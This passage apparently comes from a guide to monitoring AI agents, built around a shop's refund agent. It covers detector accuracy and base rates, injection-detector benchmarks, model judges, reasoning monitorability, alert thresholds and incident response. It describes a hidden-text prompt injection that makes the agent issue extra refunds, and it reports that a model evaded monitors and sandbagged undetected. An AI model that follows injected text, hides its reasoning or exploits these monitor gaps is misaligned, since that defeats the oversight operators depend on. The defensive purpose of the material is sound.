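Suppose the shop tests its "refund without a return" monitor on 1,000 old refunds that staff have already investigated, 20 of which were fraudulent. The monitor flags 16 of the fraudulent refunds and 49 of the 980 honest ones. Its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 5%. Its precision is 16 out of 65, or about 25%, so about three in four alerts are false alarms. If fraud became ten times rarer, recall and the false positive rate would stay the same, but precision would fall to about 3%.

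### Four kinds of evaluator

A fixed rule, such as the shop's refund-above-price monitor, tests named fields from a span against a condition. It returns yes or no and always gives the same answer for the same data. Anyone can see why it fired. It misses whatever its author didn't think of, and it fires on exceptions the author forgot, such as a refund for a lost parcel.

Statistical anomaly detection compares new runs with a baseline, as the shop's refund-volume monitor does for daily totals. The software turns each run into numbers that describe, for example, how many refunds it contains and which tool follows which. It then scores the run by how far it falls outside the usual range, and the monitor alerts above a chosen score. According to *TrajAD* (2026), common anomalies in agent runs include invalid tool parameters, endless loops and redundant actions that look plausible one at a time.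 The method needs no examples of attacks, but it measures how unusual a run is, not whether it is harmful, so it may flag refunds from a legitimate product recall and miss the white-text run.

A trained classifier is a small model adjusted until its outputs match the labels on thousands of harmless and malicious texts. It then gives each new text a probability of being malicious, such as 0.97, and texts that score above a threshold trigger an alert. *TraceAegis* (2025) identifies the user's prompt and tool responses as the two main sources of anomalies, so an operator would usually run the classifier on those texts. Classifiers tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data, and they can be very confident when they do. *DriftNet* (2026), which describes a classifier for whole agent runs, reports 14 false alarms in its test. Twelve had a probability above 0.99, so raising the threshold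 would have removed few of them. The false alarms included ordinary browsing on unfamiliar websites and routine security patches.

The fourth kind of evaluator is a language model that judges a trace. The shop's software sends the model the trace and an instruction the shop has written, such as "does any refund go beyond the complaint or the returns policy?", then extracts a score from the model's verdict, which often includes a reason. A judge can apply a policy that nobody has turned into a formula. But it may overlook a detail in a long trace, give a different verdict when run again, or accept the agent's own account of what it did. If it reads the customer's email, it may also follow the notice hidden there. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier model that judges a coding agent's actions and receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.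 Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes tool outputs because injected text usually enters through them.

| Evaluator | Input | Output | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Named fields | Yes or no | Almost nothing per check; staff time to write and update it | Misses what its author did not foresee |
| Anomaly detection | Counts and sequences from many runs | Distance from normal | Little per check; a period of clean data | Flags unusual but honest work |
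| Trained classifier | Text, or a whole session turned into numbers | Probability | Little to moderate per check; labelled examples | Fails on inputs unlike its training data |
| Model judge | Trace text and written instructions | Verdict, often with a reason | At least one model call per check, more for long traces | Overlooks details; believes misleading text |

### The base-rate problem

A company much larger than the shop might have agents that make 1,000,000 tool calls a day, 10 of them malicious. Suppose its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. On an average day, it flags 9 or 10 of the malicious calls and 1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, raising about 10,000 alerts. Precision is therefore near 0.1%, and an analyst would have to open about a thousand alerts to find each malicious call.

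Bayes' theorem gives the general formula, where *b* is the base rate (the share of calls that are malicious), *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate:

```
precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

          = (0.00001 × 0.95) / (0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.99999 × 0.01)
          ≈ 0.00095, or about 0.1%
```

Because *b* is tiny, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.095% to 0.1%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to almost 9%. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm per 105,000 harmless calls.

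When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that produced 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With one false alarm per 100,000 records, about two-thirds of alarms would be real if the detector had perfect recall, and about 58% with a more realistic recall of 70%. With one false alarm per 1,000 records, only about 2% would be real even with perfect recall, and Axelsson thought people would then ignore the alarms. He doubted that even rule-based detection could catch at least half of intrusions with only one false alarm per 100,000 records. He acknowledged that his probabilities were assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare event.

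A long period without alerts is very weak evidence about a monitor's recall, because nearly every call is harmless to begin with. In the million-call example, a call that triggers no alert is harmless more than 99.999% of the time, but this figure would be almost as high if the monitor were switched off.

Low false positive rates are also hard to demonstrate. If a monitor raises no false alarms on *n* independent harmless cases, we can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would therefore require about 300,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. Most published tests use a few hundred or a few thousand.

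### Scoring sessions and combining evaluators

The company can improve precision by scoring whole sessions instead of individual calls. If each session has ten calls, the million calls make up 100,000 sessions. If the ten malicious calls fall in different sessions, the base rate is one in 10,000, ten times the rate for individual calls, and a 1% false positive rate produces 1,000 false alerts. A session also gives the evaluator more context, but the score arrives only after the session ends.

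The gain depends on how the company computes the session's score. If it flags a session whenever any of its ten calls looks suspicious, a 1% false-alarm rate per call becomes 9.6% per session (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and the company is back to about 9,600 false alerts a day.

It could also require two monitors to flag the same call. If their errors are independent, only one harmless call in 10,000 triggers both (0.01 × 0.01), and recall falls to about 90% (0.95 × 0.95). But two monitors often make the same mistakes. A rule that looks for a warehouse return and a judge that reads the returns policy will both flag the lost coffee machine if neither has the courier's records. The last row of the table assumes that half of the harmless calls that trigger one monitor also trigger the other.

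| Method | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, scoring calls | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| One monitor, scoring sessions | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two monitors on calls, independent errors | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| Two monitors on calls, half the false alarms shared | 9.0 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

If the company alerts when either monitor flags an attack, a second monitor helps less when both tend to miss the same attacks. If their errors were independent, the two together would miss only 0.25% of attacks. But if the trace store cuts off each email before the hidden notice, every evaluator that reads from the store misses the attack, and adding a second evaluator only produces more false alarms.

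Monitors can use less compute by screening in two stages, as Anthropic does in Claude Code, with a fast filter on every call and a slower check on whatever it flags. The fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning and errs towards blocking. The slower check receives the same prompt, except that the final instruction asks it to reason carefully. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the full system blocked 0.4%. But the full system also missed more of the calls it should have blocked. On 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than its user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with the full system. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, it rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

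At a million calls a day, a 0.4% false positive rate would still produce 4,000 false alerts a day for about eight real ones. Anthropic can tolerate that rate because a false positive in its system makes the agent retry, whereas an alert sent to an analyst takes up a person's time. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Both stages use the same input, so the slower check can't correct an error caused by missing information. At the shop, a second stage would be more useful if it could also check the payment ledger.

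A person is another possible second stage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's commands. The research vendor replaced one approval prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

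People's errors were also somewhat correlated with the classifier's. The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and people caught 6 of those, or 5%. If the errors had been independent, people would have caught about 16. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the people or the classifier refused in this experiment. The testers also weren't working on their own projects. People who know the system and have time to investigate would probably do better than people clicking through prompts.

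### Tests of injection detectors

The most useful experiments for an operator measure false alarms on the kind of text that agents handle in practice. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) did this for fifteen classifiers and two model judges, using two benchmarks that simulate agents at work. AgentDojo covers tasks such as banking and travel, and τ-bench covers customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu replayed those calls without a language model and recorded the tools' outputs, which were harmless by construction. Liu then planted attacks in the data, replayed the same calls, and labelled an output as an attack if it differed from the clean version.

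For comparison, Liu also used BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code answers with planted instructions. The table shows four of the classifiers and one of the judges. The false alarm columns use each classifier's default threshold. For the attack columns, Liu set each threshold so that 1% of that benchmark's harmless texts would trigger a false alarm.

| Evaluator | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
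|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Judge based on Llama 3.1 | Not reported | Not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A company choosing a classifier by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible attack score. One false alarm is enough to block a task, so flagging 30% of outputs stopped 60% of tasks. PIGuard probably scored high on BIPIA because of its published training data, in which Liu found 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs had trained on text that looks like tool output, and Liu found no overlap between the auditable part of its data and any of the benchmarks.

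False alarm rates on ordinary prose were also a poor guide to false alarm rates on tool outputs. Another classifier, ProtectAI v2, flagged 1.2% of business emails but 66.9% of τ-bench's harmless outputs. The shop should therefore test a classifier on outputs from its own order system, which resemble τ-bench's records more than emails. Wolf Defender flagged none of τ-bench's 1,533 harmless outputs, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.2%, which would produce 2,000 false alerts per million calls.

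Most of the evaluators also did poorly on one type of attack in BIPIA, instructions to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best evaluator caught 39%, and the others that Liu broke down by attack type each caught 20% or less. Combining several of them would help little with this type. Liu's attacks all came from fixed public collections, and detectors do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

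Training a detector on harmless prompts that resemble attacks can sharply reduce false alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) tested a detector on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. The detector flagged 65.2% of them at first, and 0.6% after further training that included examples from NotInject. Because the 0.6% was measured on the same collection that supplied the training examples, the false alarm rate may be higher at a company whose harmless emails look different.

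### Tests on tool-call sequences

Attacks can also show up in the sequence of tool calls. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained several classifiers to separate harmless sessions from attacked ones. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered the calls' arguments, results, or both. Zavrak kept the tasks used for testing out of the training data.

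Zavrak's main measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. With only tool names, a hash of the arguments and the length of each reply, the detector reached 0.64. With the text of the arguments and replies, a comparable detector reached 0.92, and a simpler method based on decision trees reached 0.975. OpenTelemetry doesn't record that text by default, so an organisation that keeps the default settings may be limited to a detector only a little better than chance.

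When attacks are rare, even a detector with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes ranking prompts well from deciding well which ones to block, since a detector with good overall scores may still stop too many legitimate requests. Zavrak's best AUROC came with a recall of 92.7% and a false positive rate of 7.1%. In RAS-Eval, where attacks outnumber harmless sessions by six to one, those rates give a precision of about 99%. At one attack in 10,000 sessions, precision falls to about 0.13%.

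Several results suggest that performance in live use would be lower still. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the same types of classifier had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.78 and flagged 21% to 31% of harmless sessions. One of Zavrak's detectors caught 37% of attacks in which only the arguments were changed, for example by swapping one order number for another. All the attacks in RAS-Eval targeted a single model, whereas the harmless sessions came from eight, so the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise that model's style.

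Zavrak also shows that a weak test can make a detector look more accurate than it is. The AUROC of the version without text rose from 0.64 to 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing. It had apparently learned which tools went with which task, which doesn't help with new tasks. Zavrak cites an earlier detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic attack traces in OpenTelemetry's format, that flagged 66.7% of benign data.

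A detector's measured false positive rate depends on which test sessions are counted as harmless. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) re-examines a detector whose published rate came from sessions in which an attacker had poisoned the agent's memory but the agent had resisted. The new study gave 13 models the ordinary task of looking up stored facts, such as a meeting time, and emailing the team. The detector flagged every run in which the agent consulted its memory before sending the email, so its false positive rate depended on how often each model worked in that order. Some did so routinely.

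OpenAI reported that its live monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by deliberate tests, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. Even if every moderate alert were false, the false-alarm rate would be at most about one per 10,000 runs, far below the rates in most of these experiments. The monitor's recall is harder to know. It flagged every case that employees had reported independently, but employees may not have noticed every case.

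### Model judges on long traces

A judge that correctly detects that something went wrong may still fail to locate the error. The *TRAIL* (2025) benchmark consists of agent traces with labels on the spans that contain errors. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) tested judges on 281 of these errors. A single judge given the whole trace located 87 (31%), or 138 (49%) when it also received a description of how the agent was built. A group of specialised judges, each checking one aspect, such as tool calls or adherence to the plan, located 241 (86%).

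Part of this gain may come from raising more flags. The judge for plan adherence had a recall of 86% but low precision, and the paper recommends it for debugging, where a person reviews every flag. The agents' errors were ordinary mistakes, such as badly formatted output, so the results may not carry over to an attacker who tries to make each step look normal.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why long traces are hard to judge. The evidence for judging one step may be scattered across instructions and results many steps earlier. A failed run also usually contains several errors, some of which the agent repairs and some of which do no harm. A judge that is asked why the refund agent overpaid therefore has to identify which error caused the overpayment.

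Agreement rates for judges can also mislead. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a rule-based check with a model judge on 1,917 traces. Both assessed whether the tool results supported the agent's answer, and they agreed 77.6% of the time. But the rule accepted only 20.9% of the answers and the judge only 6.4%, so chance alone would produce about 75% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.09, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A company that validates its judge against human reviewers should ask for kappa as well as the raw percentage.

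### Written reasoning as a signal

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In the white-text run, the chain of thought might contain a line such as "head office wants every order refunded". This would be evidence that the agent had followed the hidden notice, which the trace alone can't prove. The trace leaves out private reasoning, so a company can see that reasoning only if whoever runs the model gives it separate access.

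Researchers call reasoning "monitorable" if a monitor can use it to tell whether the model is taking dangerous actions. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), this requires that whenever a harmful action takes reasoning to carry out, the model writes the incriminating part in a form the monitor can read. Reasoning that is illegible, encoded or unwritten doesn't meet this requirement. Written reasoning is also less useful for catching simple misdeeds, such as issuing one extra refund, because the model may not need any visible reasoning to carry them out.

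*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors that read only a model's actions did much worse than monitors that read its reasoning or all of its messages. In some examples, the model's reasoning mentioned a cue that had influenced its answer, but the answer did not mention it. The examples come from a small model answering questions, where the "action" is the final answer. A refund agent's tool calls leave more evidence than a final answer does, so reading its reasoning may help less.

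Giving a monitor more information doesn't always make it more accurate. When Anthropic tested its action classifier with the agent's messages and tool results included, the classifier became worse at recognising actions that went too far. Anthropic regards action checks and reasoning monitors as complementary. Action checks can catch a model that hides its intentions, and reasoning monitors can catch a bad plan whose steps look harmless.

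OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) states that the monitorability of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% for control over its own reasoning, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

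OpenAI adds that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and in its evaluations Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. When a model misbehaves less often, a monitor's precision falls unless its false positive rate falls too.

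Astra's design may be part of the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. This lets a model do more of its work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

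If a company monitors reasoning, a model upgrade can therefore reduce recall without any error message. The company can check for this by running the same planted cases of misbehaviour through the old and new models, then scoring the monitor on each run with and without access to the reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that preserving the reasoning is worthwhile only while it materially improves detection over actions alone. If access to the reasoning improves the score less with the new model, either the reasoning has become less informative or the monitoring of actions has improved. In the second case, the score without reasoning will have gone up.

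## Baseline alerts and the response to them

Even an accurate monitor is useful only if a team has switched it on and knows how to respond when it fires. The shop's monitors already contain more than twenty conditions, too many to tune at once when the shop launches its first agent. OWASP, several governments and monitoring vendors each recommend parts of a shorter starting list.

### Official guidance on monitoring

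*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is the fullest government advice. CISA (2026), one of the two US co-authors, announced it on May 1. The agencies want operators to monitor an agent's inputs, outputs and internal steps, including tool calls, memory use and privilege changes. Rules or behavioural baselines should trigger an alert or pause the agent. The agencies also recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check the agent's reports against system logs, and denying the agent write access to those logs.

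One of the agencies' scenarios could happen at the shop. An attacker compromises a scheduling component in a customer-support agent. The agent checks its permissions only at start-up, so the attacker can use its account-management functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies give no thresholds that would have caught this. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A £35 refund might qualify, but access to every customer's order history is harder to justify.

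Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is more specific about what should follow an alert. The January 2026 version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* suggests alerts for attempted unauthorised access and for too many repeated tool calls within a set time. A low-priority alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a high-priority one may require halting the agent until a person has assessed it. For a catastrophic malfunction or compromise, the operator should consider terminating the agent and switching to a fallback. The May version adds that software should refuse an action by default when the approval system fails, for example because no supervisor is reachable.

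NIST has so far described the difficulties of monitoring AI after deployment more than it has recommended solutions. Its March report, based on three workshops and a literature review, lists gaps, barriers and open questions, and notes repeated calls for more guidance on methods (NIST, 2026). Partnership on AI, Splunk and the research centre CSET had similar complaints when they wrote to NIST about agent security. All three consider logging and observability standards underdeveloped, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

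NIST also plans "overlays" that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to single agents and groups of agents. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* offered an outline only for predictive AI. (An executive order of September 29 had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) American companies therefore can't yet get a government list of agent alerts from NIST.

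Other official advice concentrates on stopping agents and recovering from incidents. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which co-wrote the joint guidance, says in shorter advice reprinted by New Business that incident plans should cover agent failures, misuse and loss of control. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called for ways to interrupt or halt an agent and for alerts on unauthorised behaviour. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends kill switches and rollback to the last known safe state in its *Agentic AI addendum introduction*.

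### Ten alerts to start with

The table below combines these recommendations with those of OWASP and Arize. It separates advice to monitor an event from advice to prevent or limit it. The OWASP entries follow the versions given by LatticeFlow and Velida.

| Alert | Who recommends monitoring it | Who recommends a preventive safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved or changed component | Arize | OWASP, ASD, IMDA: approved lists |
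| Code run outside a sandbox | Arize | OWASP, IMDA: sandboxes |
| High-risk action without approval | OWASP, Arize | OWASP, ASD, IMDA: approval by a person |
| New credential or permission | OWASP, ASD, Arize | OWASP: short-lived credentials; ASD: no self-granted privileges |
| Unusual data destination | OWASP, as part of a suspicious chain of calls | OWASP: approved destinations; ASD: approval for outgoing connections |
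| Tool-call loop | OWASP, IMDA | ASD, IMDA: rate limits |
| Spike in denied calls | IMDA; ASD gives denials priority for review | None |
| Unusual memory write | OWASP, ASD, Arize | OWASP: expiry of unverified notes |
| Stop command used | Arize | OWASP, Digital Transformation Agency: kill switches |
| Missing telemetry | None | ASD: a person approves any deletion of logs |

For three of the ten, only Arize, a vendor, recommends monitoring. But an alert on an event that a safeguard should prevent is a useful check on that safeguard. If the shop's software is set to refuse every component outside the inventory, the first alert should almost never fire, and when it does, the software has failed to refuse one.

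Each denied call means that a safeguard worked, but thirty in an hour suggest that someone is testing what the agent can reach. A stop command should also trigger an alert, because the rest of the team needs to know that the agent is off and because somebody might have stopped it by mistake or out of malice. The monitor should keep checking after the stop command and raise a critical alert if the agent makes another tool call, since that means the command didn't work.

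None of these ten alerts would fire during the white-text attack. The agent uses approved components and its own login, writes no notes, and emails only the customer who wrote in. It makes three refund calls with different arguments, so it doesn't loop. Each refund is below £300, the amount at which a manager has to approve it. The shop therefore needs at least one alert of its own, such as "refund outside the complaint", for the action that can cost it the most.

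### Why missing telemetry needs its own alert

All the other alerts depend on data arriving, and a dashboard can be empty because the agent behaved well or because its instrumentation crashed. According to Splunk's *Monitor security risks*, the value "No detected risks" can mean that nobody connected the application to the scanning product or that the risk evaluation failed to run.

Data can also go missing because someone removed it. The joint guidance describes an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, since its permissions allow the deletion even though the insider isn't an administrator.

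A silence alert based only on elapsed time is hard to set. Suppose emails reach the shop independently at night, at an average of five an hour. The chance of none in a given hour is *e*⁻⁵, or 0.7%, so an alert for an hour without email would fire falsely on about 5% of eight-hour nights. An alert for 15 minutes without email would fire far more often.

The shop can avoid this problem by comparing the number of runs started with the number of traces stored, and it can also compare the number of traces with the number of scores. If all 120 traces from an hour arrived but only 84 have scores, the evaluator skipped 36 runs, and any attack among them went unchecked. The comparison must allow a few minutes for traces to arrive.

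A regular test run, often called a heartbeat, checks that monitoring still works during quiet hours. Every ten minutes, the shop could send its agent an email from a test customer and expect a scored trace within two minutes. A separate system should watch for the result, since a monitoring platform that has stopped can't report its own failure. The heartbeat misses gaps that affect only real runs, such as a refund function that lost its instrumentation in an update, so the shop still needs the counts.

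The team also has to decide whether the agent may keep working while its telemetry is down. IMDA's rule for failed approval systems could apply here too. For example, the agent might keep answering questions about delivery dates while the shop's software holds every refund until the telemetry returns.

### Setting thresholds and testing them

Several of the ten alerts need no threshold because a single event, such as a script running outside the sandbox, is enough to trigger them. Alerts for loops, denied calls and memory writes do need thresholds, which the organization can set using data from a few weeks in which it checked samples of runs and found nothing wrong.

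Suppose the shop counts denied calls for 28 days, or 672 hours:

| Denied calls in the hour | Number of hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 600 |
| 1 | 52 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 |

The average is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.51. A common rule sets the threshold three standard deviations above the average, which is 1.7 here, so the alert would fire at two denied calls. It would have fired in 20 of the hours, or five times a week, in a period with no known attack. The rule suits data that are spread evenly around an average, which counts of rare events are not.

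A better method is to start from the number of false alarms the team can investigate. With a threshold of three denied calls, the alert would have fired six times in the four weeks, and with a threshold of four it would have fired once. If the team can investigate only one false alarm a month from this monitor, it should choose four. It should also find out what caused the hour with six denied calls before it accepts the four weeks as a baseline.

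The team's time for investigating alerts has to cover all the alerts on all the agents. If an agent has ten alerts, and each produces one false alarm a week that takes 20 minutes to investigate, the team needs a little over three hours a week for that agent. Fifty agents with the same settings would take 167 hours a week, the work of about four full-time analysts.

There are few public figures on alert volumes in practice. OpenAI's internal monitor raised roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, or about seven a day, including deliberate tests. At 20 minutes each, they would take one person a little over two hours a day. At that rate, the imaginary company whose monitor raised 10,000 alerts a day would need more than 400 analysts. A low volume is manageable, but it could be low because the operator set the threshold too high to catch much.

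The shop can test its alerts by planting events and checking whether the alerts fire. A test script can load a harmless plug-in that isn't in the inventory, request a forbidden record four times, or refund £350 on a dummy order without an approval. The script should make these calls itself, through a test account with the agent's permissions, because if it asks the agent to misbehave and the agent declines, the monitor goes untested. The joint guidance also warns that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations.

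Planting three denied calls and then four shows whether the alert threshold is where the team thinks it is. The test should run until a person has received the alert, since a working monitor can still send its notice to someone who has left the company. Some tests should happen at night. A perfect score on a few tests is only modest evidence. If the alert catches all of 20 independent planted events, the team can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of events like those.

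### From evaluator score to containment

In the white-text run, the agent refunds the kettle at 14:02:07, the toaster a second later and the coffee machine a second after that. An evaluator compares each refund with the orders in the visible complaint and labels the last two "outside". The shop's monitors check for new labels every five minutes, and at 14:05 they raise four alerts. "Refund outside the complaint" fires twice, "refund without a return" fires for the coffee machine, and "many refunds" fires for the whole run.

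The alerting software should combine these four alerts into one incident because they share a trace id. It keeps the highest severity among them, which is "high". The joint guidance recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Here the shop could lose £308 and may not be able to recover it. The shop could treat "high" as IMDA's middle level, at which the agent waits until a person assesses the case.

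Grouping can also hide an attack. If the software mutes repeats of "refund outside the complaint" for an hour, an attacker can trigger the alert with a small refund and take larger ones while it is muted. The software should notify the analyst again when the incident's refund total passes a set amount or a second customer appears in the incident.

The incident then has to reach the SIEM, where it joins events from firewalls, mail servers and dozens of other products. Many security teams translate such events into the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), an open standard for naming their fields. OpenTelemetry's names describe what the agent did, while OCSF's describe what a security product found. The shop's incident would become a "detection finding":

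```
class_uid             2004   (detection finding)
activity_id           1      (create)
severity_id           4      (high)
status_id             1      (new)
count                 4
finding_info.title    "Refunds outside the complaint"
finding_info.uid      the incident's id
unmapped.trace_id     the trace id
```

If the version of OCSF that the SIEM accepts has no field for the trace id, the id can go under `unmapped`, as here. If the id is dropped in translation, the analyst has a title but no way to find the run. The customer's email should stay in the trace store, because far more people can usually read the SIEM.

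Without the finding, the SIEM would show three ordinary refunds by an authorised account. The joint guidance describes the same problem with a hijacked procurement agent. Because the agent's identity is trusted, its audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. Ready-made detections may not help. Splunk's listed risk types cover prompt injection, code, and personal, health and payment-card data. They correspond to OWASP's older list for language models, and none covers a refund that the customer never asked for.

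An analyst opens the incident at 14:10 and follows the trace id. The questions below are in the order that helps most with containment:

| Question | Where the analyst looks |
|---|---|
| Is it still happening? | Payment ledger and traces since 14:02 |
| Has anyone else sent the same text? | A search of stored emails for the hidden notice |
| Whose login did the agent use? | The shop's own field on the span; the identity service |
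| What else did the run change? | Memory store; messages to other agents |
| Can the shop stop the payments? | Payment service |
| Why did the agent do it? | Full trace, and repeat runs without the hidden text |

Answering the last question may take days, but the analyst can act without the answer. The answers to the first two determine how much to shut down. If one customer sent the text, freezing refunds on that account is enough, and other customers notice nothing. If fifteen customers sent it, the analyst should take away the agent's permission to issue refunds and hand complaints to staff.

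Suppose the search finds more copies, and at 14:15 the analyst revokes the agent's credentials. This may not take effect at once, because many services accept an access token until it expires, perhaps an hour later, without checking with the identity service that it is still valid. The attacker in the agencies' support-desk scenario benefited from the same kind of outdated permission. The analyst should also block the agent's account at the payment server, then confirm that the server refuses a test call. By 14:16 the agent can no longer issue refunds.

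Replacing the agent's credentials is only part of the cleanup. If the run saved a note such as "this customer need not return goods", the restarted agent will still follow it. Rolling back the agent's memory removes the note but doesn't recover money, so someone also has to ask the payment service to cancel any payments it hasn't yet sent.

Meanwhile the evidence has started to age. The shop deletes traces after 14 days, so the analyst places a hold on this one and copies everything needed to repeat the run:

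- the email as the model received it, and the returns policy in force that day
- the tool definitions and the model's name
- any notes that the agent read or wrote
- the payment server's log and the record of who revoked what, and when

A hash of each copied file, stored where neither the agent nor the analyst can change it, will later show whether anyone has altered the copy. The analyst should save the agent's working memory before restarting the process, because a restart erases it.

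### The timing condition

The response stops the harm only if it finishes first:

```
detection + decision + containment  <  time until the harm is complete
```

Detection time includes the wait for the trace to arrive, the evaluator's run time and the wait for the next check. If a monitor checks every five minutes, an agent that makes five calls a second can make up to 1,500 calls between the start of the trouble and the next check, and will make 750 on average.

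Deciding how to respond often takes even longer. If an analyst needs ten minutes and containment takes one, the agent makes another 3,300 calls after the alert, on top of up to 1,500 before it, for a worst case of 4,800. Running the check every ten seconds would reduce the 1,500 to 50 but would not change the 3,300. If the alert arrives at 2 a.m. and nobody reads it until 9 a.m., the agent can make 126,000 calls in between. The agencies behind the joint guidance acknowledge that agents can outpace human monitoring.

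Whether a given delay is acceptable depends on the harm:

| Event | Time until the harm is complete | Time to respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-text refunds, paid at once | 1 second | 14 minutes | Too late |
| The same refunds, held for 30 minutes before payment | 30 minutes | 14 minutes | In time |
| False recall notice, 400 refunds at two a second | 200 seconds | 37 seconds, with an automatic pause | Stops about 327 refunds |
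| False note saved on 1 June and used on 22 June | 21 days | One working day | In time |

The monitors and staff are the same in the first two rows. The shop gained its half hour by slowing the harm, which may be cheaper than speeding up the analyst. In the recall case, the monitor from the earlier example checks every ten seconds for more than 50 effects of one cause. If it counts only refunds, it fires at most 36 seconds after the first refund, and software pauses the agent a second later. The shop still loses about £2,555 of the £14,000.

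When losses build up in this way, the shop can decide how much it is willing to lose and work backwards to a rate limit. An agent that issues two £35 refunds a second loses £500 in about seven seconds, which is faster than any analyst can respond. If the response takes 16 minutes (five for detection, ten for the decision and one for containment), the agent must be limited to 14 refunds in that time, or about one every 69 seconds, to keep losses below £500. That limit would slow down honest customers only on busy days.

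Automatic containment shortens the response by removing the wait for a person to decide. If a check runs every ten seconds and a pause takes one second, an agent making five calls a second can make at most 55 calls before it stops. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. In a filing summarised by the Technology Policy Institute, Elastic proposes a security centre that isolates suspicious agents and rolls back their actions before failures spread.

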